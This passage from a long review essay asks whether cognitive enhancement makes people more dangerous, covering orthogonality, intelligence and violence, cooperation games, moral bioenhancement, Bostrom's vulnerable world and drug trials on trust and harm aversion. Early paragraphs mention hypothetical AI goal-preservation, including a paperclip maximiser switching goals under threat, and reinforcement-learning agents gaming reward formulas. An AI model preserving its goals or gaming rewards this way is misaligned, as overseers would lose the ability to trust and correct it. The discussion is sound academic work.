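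In reply, Häggström (2021) accepts in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that such a machine could think about its goals, but argues that it could judge other goals only by its present one. A machine built to maximise paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and so would nearly always keep the goal it had.

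Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. Changing its goal would now produce more paperclips, so the machine changes it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, conclude from such cases that a strong version of the thesis is false, because some environments lead an intelligent agent to abandon its original goal, but this does not rule out a weaker version.

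Häggström also concedes that his reply would fail if three contested claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will necessarily act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even then people might not be safe, because if the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI might replace human brains with some arrangement of matter that produced more of it.

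In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. Dung answers that this view only restricts what we may call a sincere judgement. If an AI declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, the view would imply that its judgement was not sincere, but the harm would be the same.

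Dung adds some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it according to a formula. They can train systems to do very well on a great variety of formulas, including pointless ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung says it is an open question whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce a system able to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

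Häggström and Dung make the stronger argument about what is possible. But their reply assumes a mind with a definite final goal, and people may not have one. Häggström himself suggests that humans change their aims so readily because they do not clearly know what those aims are. Dung allows that the orthogonality thesis could be true of AI and false of humans. A mind with goals as vague as ours might reconsider them as we do, though it could end up with worse ones.

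### Intelligence and violent crime

Studies of people can show how intelligence and violence are related in humans, but not what is possible for every mind. The largest, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, who were tested at conscription around the age of 18, to court records from 1973 to 2009. The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. In the study's sample of brothers, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8.

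Poverty or a troubled home might explain both low scores and violence. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size made almost no difference to the link, but such measures are crude. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their background.

| Men compared | Coefficient across all the men in the group | Coefficient within pairs of brothers |
|---|---|---|
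| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |

The coefficients come from a probit model, which places each man's risk on a bell curve, and they estimate how far one extra point on the test moves him along it. If a man's chance of a violent conviction was 5.5 per cent, a score two points higher would correspond to a chance of about 2.4 per cent with a coefficient of −0.19, or about 3.6 per cent with −0.10.

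Part of the drop within pairs is an artefact, because random test errors matter more when researchers compare two similar people. But if error were the only cause of the drop, a reasonably accurate test would have given a figure between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers. Frisell and colleagues conclude that things brothers share, perhaps including how their parents raised them, explain some but not most of the association.

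The study does not prove that higher intelligence prevents violence. Impulsivity could contribute to both low scores and crime, and comparing brothers can't separate its effect from that of intelligence. Intelligent offenders may also be harder to catch and convict. And the study counted crimes such as assault, robbery and murder, not officials' decisions to start wars or engineers' decisions to ignore a warning.

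Studies of psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness and antisocial behaviour, test more directly whether intelligence makes people care. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria, thought that psychopaths were usually cleverer than average, but later research does not support him. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, intelligence is only weakly associated with scores on the standard psychopathy checklist, though a total score may hide components that relate to intelligence in opposite ways. Intelligence therefore does not offer much protection against callousness. Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which the more intelligent psychopaths were, if anything, more prone to violence.

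### Intelligence and cooperation

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran this and similar games with 792 participants. In the main experiment they gave students a reasoning test and then, without telling them why, divided them into groups with higher and lower scores. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner.

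Both groups began by cooperating at similar rates. By the end, the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40 per cent. A player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately, but lost 23 points in every later round if the partner retaliated for the rest of the match. With an average of three more rounds, the net loss was 67 points. The lower-scoring players more often took the immediate gain and ended a working partnership.

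Kindness does not seem to explain the difference. The two groups were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The higher-scoring players punished defectors at least as harshly as the lower-scoring players did. When the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher-scoring players. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated about equally once they had coordinated. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators".

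Older experiments show the same tendency. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma studies run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The study compared universities, which differ in many ways besides their students' intelligence.

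Results are less consistent when the players meet only once. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent players cooperated less. But Stephen Burks and colleagues had trainee truck drivers play a game in which the second player saw the first player's choice before responding, and found that more intelligent trainees were more generous when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had not.

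Knowing about a difference in ability can also damage trust. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a game where players wanted to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force their preferred outcome.

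Better cooperation within a group can harm outsiders, because keeping agreements helps a group run both hospitals and armies. In Wrangham's account of human evolution, people became effective killers partly because they learned to act together.

### Fewer harmful acts, more harm

Greater intelligence could increase the total harm people cause even if it makes them less violent, because expected harm is the rate of harmful acts multiplied by the average damage per act.

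A hypothetical society has 10 harmful acts a year, each of which kills 10 people, so 100 people die. Its members then become more intelligent and commit half as many harmful acts, but better technology makes each act ten times as deadly. Five acts now kill 100 people each, so deaths rise fivefold to 500 a year, although a count of acts alone would show violence halving. To keep deaths at 100 a year, the number of acts would have to fall by 90 per cent.

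These numbers are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (Schneier on Security, 2017), Schneier accepts Pinker's evidence of a long decline in violence, but warns that a trend over centuries can't predict whether next year will be better or worse. The Swedish study has a similar limit, because a lower rate of assault is weak evidence about the rare events that cause most deaths.

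The multiplication works differently for extinction, because no act can do more damage than killing everyone. Once people have the means to do that, more power may make an attempt easier but can't make it more damaging, so greater damage can't offset a lower rate. If the yearly chance of extinction fell from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance over a century would fall from about 63 to 39 per cent. The most dangerous period would therefore be the one in which intelligence increased the number of people or machines able to cause a catastrophe faster than it made them careful.

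### Minds beyond the human range

The human studies cover a narrow range of intelligence. The Swedish scale gave the same top mark to roughly the highest-scoring 4 per cent of men, and that mark was only two standard deviations above the average. The data therefore can't show whether violence keeps falling among exceptionally intelligent people, let alone among minds far more intelligent than they are.

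All the participants were also human. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical in structure, though the two seem very different. Intelligence might reduce violence in humans by helping them restrain their tempers or imagine how a victim feels, but neither effect would occur in a mind with no temper and no sympathy.

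The existing results are a reasonable if uncertain guide to modestly enhanced people, who would still have human brains and need other people's help. The results become less reliable as the gap in ability grows, even if the enhanced person's feelings stay the same. In Singer's account, a person has to give reasons that the tribe will accept. Pinker's reasoners can hurt one another, and players in the repeated games can retaliate. A mind that didn't need anyone's consent to get what it wanted, and that nobody could punish, would lose these incentives to cooperate. It might still treat others well, but only if it already cared about them.

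## Why would enhancement be dangerous if only a few people are malicious?

Even if cognitive enhancement made people less violent on average, it could still be dangerous, because one person with the right weapon might kill more people than all the murderers in history. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu built their best-known argument on this possibility. They published it in 2008, defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) and expanded it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They reason roughly as follows:

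1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose members all knew one another and whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings.
2. It is easier to cause great harm than to provide an equally great benefit.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to cause great harm.
4. Scientific progress gives more people the means to cause it.
5. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress.

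They conclude that until people also become morally better, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and faster progress makes them even worse in that respect. They think moral education has achieved too little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, so they want researchers to look for biological ways to improve people morally as well.

In the mid-twentieth century, only a few states acquired the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. The worst thing anyone could do with that power is to cause what they call ultimate harm, making worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. This definition is so demanding that a virus that killed every human being but left other animals with lives worth living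 would not be an ultimate harm, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument combines two dangers. Ordinary people who care mainly about their families and neighbours may let the climate deteriorate, but they don't engineer plagues. A few malicious people might, whatever sort of group our ancestors lived in. Persson and Savulescu hope to reduce both dangers by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, but a treatment that made the average person more generous might have no effect on a psychopath.

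### Harming and benefiting

Persson and Savulescu give the example of a driver. Most people with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill several strangers. Very few will ever have the chance to save as many lives, because they would have to come across people in mortal danger and be able to remove the danger.

The British bioethicist John Harris rejects the comparison. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2011), he describes how the passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in 2009. The plane was carrying 290 people, about nine times as many as the gunman killed at Virginia Tech in 2007, which was Persson and Savulescu's example. His other main example is vaccines. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication also protects every later generation.

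Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else was trying to end them. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, with a programme that covered every country, whereas terrorists could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus in the world's major airports. They would also need less medical knowledge than eradication required. Colonists infected Indigenous people in Australia and America simply by handing out contaminated blankets.

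Persson and Savulescu explain the asymmetry by comparing a life to a house of cards. Removing one card brings the house down, but keeping it up requires nearly all of them. They infer that killing someone does more harm than saving the same person does good, because the killer takes away the victim's whole future, while the rescuer provides only one of the many things that future depends on.

This inference conflicts with Persson and Savulescu's own definition of a benefit, which is an act that leaves someone better off than they would otherwise have been. If a woman pulled from a river lives another forty years, the rescue gave her those years, which are exactly what drowning her would have taken away. Their reasoning about ultimate harm has the same flaw. Harris points out that someone who shoots a madman about to set off a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the madman would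 have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescuer has not made the world permanently safe, because another madman might try tomorrow. But if the second madman was going to succeed, the first would have ended the world only a day earlier, so the harm he threatened was no greater than the benefit of stopping him.

People do have far more opportunities to kill than to rescue. A complex system can also fail in many ways, so defenders have to guard against all of them while an attacker needs only one. The rest of the argument depends only on these two points.

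### The many-hands formula

Persson and Savulescu argue in words, but a short formula captures the core of their case. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of trying and succeeding in any given year. If the attempts are independent, the risk builds up across people just as a small yearly risk builds up over centuries, and the yearly total is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

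Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that such a risk approaches certainty as more people become able to act alone. The physician John Sotos has used a similar model to estimate how long technological civilisations last. The table uses a p of 1 in 100,000, then half that.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk if p is 1 in 100,000 | Yearly risk if p is 1 in 200,000 |
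|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 9.5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 100,000 | 63 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

Halving p nearly halves the risk when 10,000 people have the means, but hardly changes it when a million do. Moral improvement would therefore have to come before the means spread widely, or be enormous. To bring the yearly risk from a million people down to 1 per cent, p would have to fall about a thousandfold.

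Nobody knows the value of p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. This shows that some organised groups want to kill on a huge scale, but even people who would destroy a city may not want to kill everyone, including their own families and followers. So p is probably much higher for destroying a city than for destroying the human species.

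The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers recruit and imitate one another. At the table's rates, 10,000 capable people would produce one successful attack every ten years on average. If attacks came in batches of five, there would be one batch every fifty years on average, and the chance of at least one attack in a given year would fall from 9.5 to about 2 per cent. A batch would do more damage than a single attack if each attack destroyed one city, but not if a single attack killed everyone.

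All attackers also depend on the same facts of physics and biology. Suppose there is an even chance that no individual could ever carry out the attack, and an even chance that p is 2 in 100,000. The average value of p is still 1 in 100,000, but the yearly risk from a million people is about 50 per cent, because in half the cases every attempt fails. The near certainty in the table therefore requires both a large number of people and confidence that the attack is feasible.

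It is also unlikely that p is the same for everyone. The first people able to make a new weapon are usually specialists whom employers can screen, and Bostrom suggests closer vetting of staff in some biological laboratories for this reason. As the method becomes easier, people whom nobody has screened can use it too, so p may rise along with N. Enhancement could lower p if the link between higher test scores and fewer violent convictions in the Swedish study is partly causal. But if enhancement halved p and raised N from 10,000 to 100,000, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5 to 39 per cent.

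Defence can lower p, which depends on whether attempts succeed as well as on how many people make them. If a million people were capable of an attack, stopping 99.9 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent. Harris expects cognitively enhanced scientists to help, for example by making a vaccine against an engineered virus in time. Persson and Savulescu reply that protection against one disease leaves people exposed to others. Their example was Ebola, for which the only vaccine they knew of had worked in monkeys and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved a practical Ebola vaccine for people in 2019, which supports Harris's optimism about science but also shows how long a defence can take. If 10,000 people could have made such a weapon during a ten-year wait, the chance of at least one successful attack would have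 been 63 per cent at the table's rate.

### Accidents and the limits of better character

Harris thinks malice is only part of the problem. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots and that one might be too many. A careless researcher could release a virus as lethal as anything a terrorist would make. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous. They reply that they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not sufficient.

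The reply is fair, but it implies a limit to what moral enhancement could achieve. If accidents made up half of p, removing all malice would only reduce the yearly risk posed by 10,000 people from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Kinder people might take more care, but they could still miscalculate. Harris expects cognitive enhancement to make such errors less common. It might do so for a given task, but it would also enable more people to attempt dangerous tasks.

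Harris notices another difficulty in Persson and Savulescu's 2008 article. They wrote that moral enhancement would have to extend to everyone, since a very few malicious people would be enough to endanger the rest, yet they said only that it could "reduce malevolence", not abolish it. If there were hundreds of thousands of malicious people, a treatment that worked on 99 per cent of them would still leave thousands malicious. It would be worth having if only a few people had access to the weapons, but it could not make those weapons safe for everyone to have.

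Moral enhancement could also reduce freedom. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective. Harris objects that being good is worthless without the "freedom to fall", a phrase he takes from John Milton, and adds that he would not want to trade freedom for survival. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their decisions, a treatment that makes them do what they believe is right more often takes away no freedom. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a decision, no treatment can be completely effective, so some freedom will remain.

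Their answer covers the choices people make after the treatment, but not the choice of whether to have it, which a compulsory programme would take away. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) reports that Harris has since written that he has "no antipathy at all to moral enhancement per se". He remains more worried than they are that biological methods would bypass a person's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want people to feel more sympathy in response to good reasons for it, because many people already know what they ought to do and fail to do it.

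### Should science wait?

If more knowledge gives malicious people better weapons, the argument seems to count against all research. Elizabeth Fenton makes this objection in *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010). Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to take part. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well. It could be enormous for people with failing crops or diseases that have no cure yet.

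Fenton also argues that refusing to enhance people may itself threaten our survival. If climate change becomes irreversible before unenhanced scientists find a solution, refusing enhancement for the sake of safety will have made that catastrophe more likely.

Whether Fenton is right depends on which dangers progress would remove. At the table's rates, an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 capable people adds about 8.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. Removing natural threats such as asteroids could not offset that increase, because our species would not have lasted hundreds of thousands of years if those threats had a several per cent chance of killing everyone each year. Fenton's argument that progress would help us survive therefore depends mainly on dangers that people have created, such as climate change, unless the true value of p is far lower than 1 in 100,000. The true value may well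 be that low, and the benefits to sick and poor people would count even if they did nothing for survival.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they oppose science as a whole. They say that progress is worse in one respect but can still be better overall. But they have also speculated that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, when people first gained the means to cause ultimate harm, and that this will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. At least for that period, they come close to accepting the conclusion that Fenton finds implausible.

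Their proposal also faces a practical difficulty, because drugs or genetic methods that made people more moral would require major scientific advances. Fenton calls this a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" dilemma, because research into moral enhancement adds to the knowledge that malicious people could misuse, while stopping it would leave people as they are. Harris had already objected that people would die every day that cognitive enhancement was delayed, because cures would arrive later. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), Emma Gordon and Viola Ragonese develop Fenton's point by adding that the delay would also postpone moral enhancement, since cognitively enhanced researchers would probably discover it sooner. Waiting for moral enhancement before allowing cognitive enhancement would therefore prolong the danger that made moral enhancement seem urgent.

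They propose that regulators first offer cognitive enhancement only to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had developed a safe and effective method, members of the public could receive cognitive enhancement only if they accepted moral enhancement first.

The plan is to keep N in the formula small until p has fallen. It works only if the first stage is short and access stays restricted. A thousand researchers with the table's value of p would create a risk of about 9.5 per cent over ten years, the same as 10,000 people would in one. Regulators could choose researchers with a lower p, but they would also have to prevent theft of the drugs or devices and stop other countries from selling them. The plan also does little about knowledge that has already spread, which unenhanced people can use.

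Persson and Savulescu's position on cognitive enhancement changed, or at least became clearer. In their 2008 article they found sufficient reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future", according to Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. That sounds like a call to wait, and Harris read it that way, but Persson and Savulescu rejected this reading in their 2011 reply. They wrote that it would hardly be coherent to halt the cognitive enhancement that might help scientists find a moral treatment in time, and asked, "Why can't we have both?" Their considered view is that research should continue, sped up by cognitive enhancement, and that some of this research should be directed at moral bioenhancement.

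This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes the proposal less protective. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective moral treatments may take too long to arrive. If cognitive enhancement comes first, the number of capable people will grow while their motives stay the same, which is the danger described in the argument. Their proposal must therefore rely on faster research producing a moral treatment before it causes a catastrophe.

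Carter and Gordon question whether cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated at all. They argue that a flourishing mind has wisdom as well as knowledge, and that wisdom includes knowing how to live well. Their example is Derek, who has memorised a vast number of sports statistics but has ruined his friendships and can't make sensible everyday decisions. On their view, Derek's thinking is defective however many facts he knows, so anyone trying to enhance his mind properly would also be aiming at some moral improvement.

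That is a reasonable ideal of cognitive enhancement, but it offers little reassurance about actual products. A pill that improved memory and concentration would help a bomb-maker whether or not it met that ideal. To meet it, developers would have to find methods that reliably made people wiser, which could be as hard as making them kinder.

### Character or institutions?

Bostrom has much the same fear as Persson and Savulescu but looks mainly to institutions for protection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

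Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", want to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade, which is far less than ultimate harm. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

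As an illustration, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been nearly impossible, and so would keeping the method secret, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Several hundred people, each with their own grievance or delusion, could then have destroyed civilisation by destroying one city each. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck.

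He doubts that changing people's motives would do much against this kind of threat. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, and the number could be anywhere from one to several thousand. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely, the probability of that is log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

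Bostrom's estimate applies to a weapon that is already easy to make. He agrees that when only a small group can make it, better motives within that group could reduce the risk substantially, as halving p does in the upper rows of the table. His disagreement with Persson and Savulescu is therefore partly about timing. Moral enhancement would do the most good when few people had the means of destruction, but Persson and Savulescu do not expect it to be available soon.

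Other black balls would be dangerous even if nobody were malicious. If new technology let a country destroy its rival's nuclear arsenal by striking first, each government might attack out of fear that the other would. Better character could help here, because only a few governments would be involved, and Bostrom says the danger would be much smaller if they trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do.

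Improving people's character would help less where billions of people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines an activity that saves each participant a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes part. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, they would avoid disaster only if the actual saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

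Bostrom concludes that general protection would require both policing that could stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction and global governance that could make states cooperate when the stakes were highest. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI scans the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

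Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. It could make a dictatorship permanent, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Stronger policing within states could also make war between them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives some reason to accept these dangers, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

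Persson and Savulescu have imagined something even more intrusive, a computer called the "God Machine" that monitors every human mind and changes a person's decision just before they commit murder, torture or rape, but allows lesser wrongs such as tax evasion. They use it only to test intuitions about freedom and don't expect anyone to build it. When Harris asked who would regulate the machine, they suggested an elected assembly, but added that the machine should stop the assembly from ever legalising the worst acts, because democracies make mistakes, as when Germans voted for Hitler.

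Compulsory moral enhancement would raise the same problem of control. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) argues that a worldwide programme would need rules before it began, and that the people writing them would still have the moral defects the programme was meant to cure. The objection applies at least as strongly to Bostrom's police and world government. Improvement may still be possible, since imperfect people have often written laws that restrained them. But the distribution of power matters, because a small group that controlled everyone else's surveillance or treatment could do enormous damage if even one of its leaders was malicious.

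Better character and better institutions might also support each other. Bostrom allows that if many people became slightly more benevolent, they might cooperate more readily and accept stronger institutions, even if the most dangerous individuals did not change.

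## Can destructive dispositions be reduced by biological means?

People would have less to fear from enhancement if it could weaken the destructive tendencies they expect it to amplify. Persson and Savulescu think it could, because altruism and the sense of justice seem to have a biological basis. They report that identical twins tend to be alike in both, and that women generally have more empathy than men and commit fewer murders. They suggest using biological methods to make men in general more like the men whose levels of empathy and aggression are closest to women's. But a trait can have a biological basis without anyone knowing how to adjust it safely. Researchers have tried to change such traits with the hormone oxytocin, antidepressants and weak electric currents.

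### Oxytocin, trust and loyalty

In 2005 a team that included the Zurich economist Ernst Fehr reported that men became more trusting after inhaling oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. The men played the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another. The sender can make a large profit, but the partner can also return nothing. By 2015 six studies had failed to reproduce the result, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*.

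Fehr then helped run a much larger test, with the main hypothesis registered in advance. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues report giving 677 men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or salt water. Some of the men met in groups of eight before the game, and the rest never saw their partners. The researchers expected oxytocin to increase trust most among men who had met, but it made no difference to those men. It seemed to increase trust only among distrustful men who had not met their partners. The researchers had not predicted this, so they advised caution.

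Later tests of that exception have produced conflicting results. University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Fehr, Declerck and others with 359 distrustful men, those who inhaled oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more money than those given a placebo. But Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, found no evidence of an effect among 211 people. When they added 321 participants from the 2020 study, they concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories. How trusting people were beforehand made no difference. The Zurich experiment is better evidence about distrustful men, because the researchers recruited only such men and predicted the result in advance. It doesn't show that oxytocin increases trust in general, and it did not include women.

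Even a reliable increase in trust might not make anyone less dangerous. The game measures how far people will rely on a stranger, not whether they would hurt one. Trust can also help people do harm together, since conspirators need to trust each other.

Oxytocin can also strengthen loyalty to one's own group. In 2011 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it increased ethnocentric behaviour, mainly by making people favour their own group and to a lesser extent by making them think worse of others, according to a summary in *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*. The review *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* describes an experiment in which Dutch participants who inhaled oxytocin liked other Dutch people more. Across such studies, the hormone neither raised nor lowered concern for outsiders.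 In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012), men played a game between rival groups, and oxytocin made them less cooperative towards the rival group when vulnerable members of their own group stood to lose.

The setting can reverse this pattern. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance and rejection* reports that, after inhaling oxytocin, Black participants felt more liking for members of another group who had given them friendly feedback, and cooperated with them more. A person's past seems to matter too. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which the hormone increased donations by people who had suffered more adversity as children. A treatment that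 made people kinder to those who already seemed friendly would do little to prevent war, which depends on loyalty within each side.

### Antidepressants and the reluctance to harm

Some antidepressants raise the level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett et al., 2010) compared one of these antidepressants, citalopram, with another drug and a placebo. The study tested only 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. The volunteers considered dilemmas such as whether to kill an innocent person to save five others. On citalopram they were more likely to call the killing forbidden if the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. On citalopram they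 refused fewer unfair offers. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy, who were presumably the least inclined to harm others anyway.

Five years later, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, tested decisions about real pain. Their 89 volunteers took citalopram or a placebo and then chose how many mild electric shocks to trade for money. Sometimes the shocks were for themselves and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, the researchers modelled the value of each trade as

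ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with κ close to 1 would pay a great deal to prevent a single one. A person is indifferent when the payment per shock equals κ/(1 − κ).

That price averaged 44p on the placebo and 73p on citalopram for shocks to the stranger, and 35p and 60p for shocks to the volunteers themselves. Citalopram therefore made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, but it did not make them care more about strangers relative to themselves. In a parallel experiment with 86 other volunteers, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the extra concern that people normally showed for the stranger. Those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session, so drugs can evidently increase people's willingness to harm others as well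 as reduce it.

A single dose of citalopram may also encourage cooperation. Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, gave 41 people the drug or a placebo before they played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Those on citalopram cooperated about 20 percentage points more often, though with so few participants the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 37 points.

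Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, tested whether sertraline, another antidepressant that raises serotonin, would prevent actual violence. Their Australian trial randomly assigned 630 highly impulsive men with at least two convictions for violence to take sertraline or a placebo for a year. In the sertraline group, 22.6 per cent were convicted of a violent offence committed within that year, compared with 22.5 per cent in the placebo group. The result is statistically consistent with anything from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of a third. Only 204 men were still taking part after twelve months, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of prescribing sertraline than of taking it consistently.

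Over two years, 28.2 per cent of men in the sertraline group committed domestic violence offences, compared with 35.7 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers chose the two-year comparison only after the trial, so the result needs confirmation.

The staff may have helped more than the drug. All the men in the trial could talk to nurses, psychologists and psychiatrists, who telephoned every week and sometimes went to court with them. In *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared the placebo group with 149 men who had begun the preliminary stage but dropped out or had to leave. After adjusting for differences in background, they estimated that taking part in the placebo group was associated with 0.19 fewer violent offences per man over a year. However, this comparison was not randomised. The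 men who left had longer criminal records and may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

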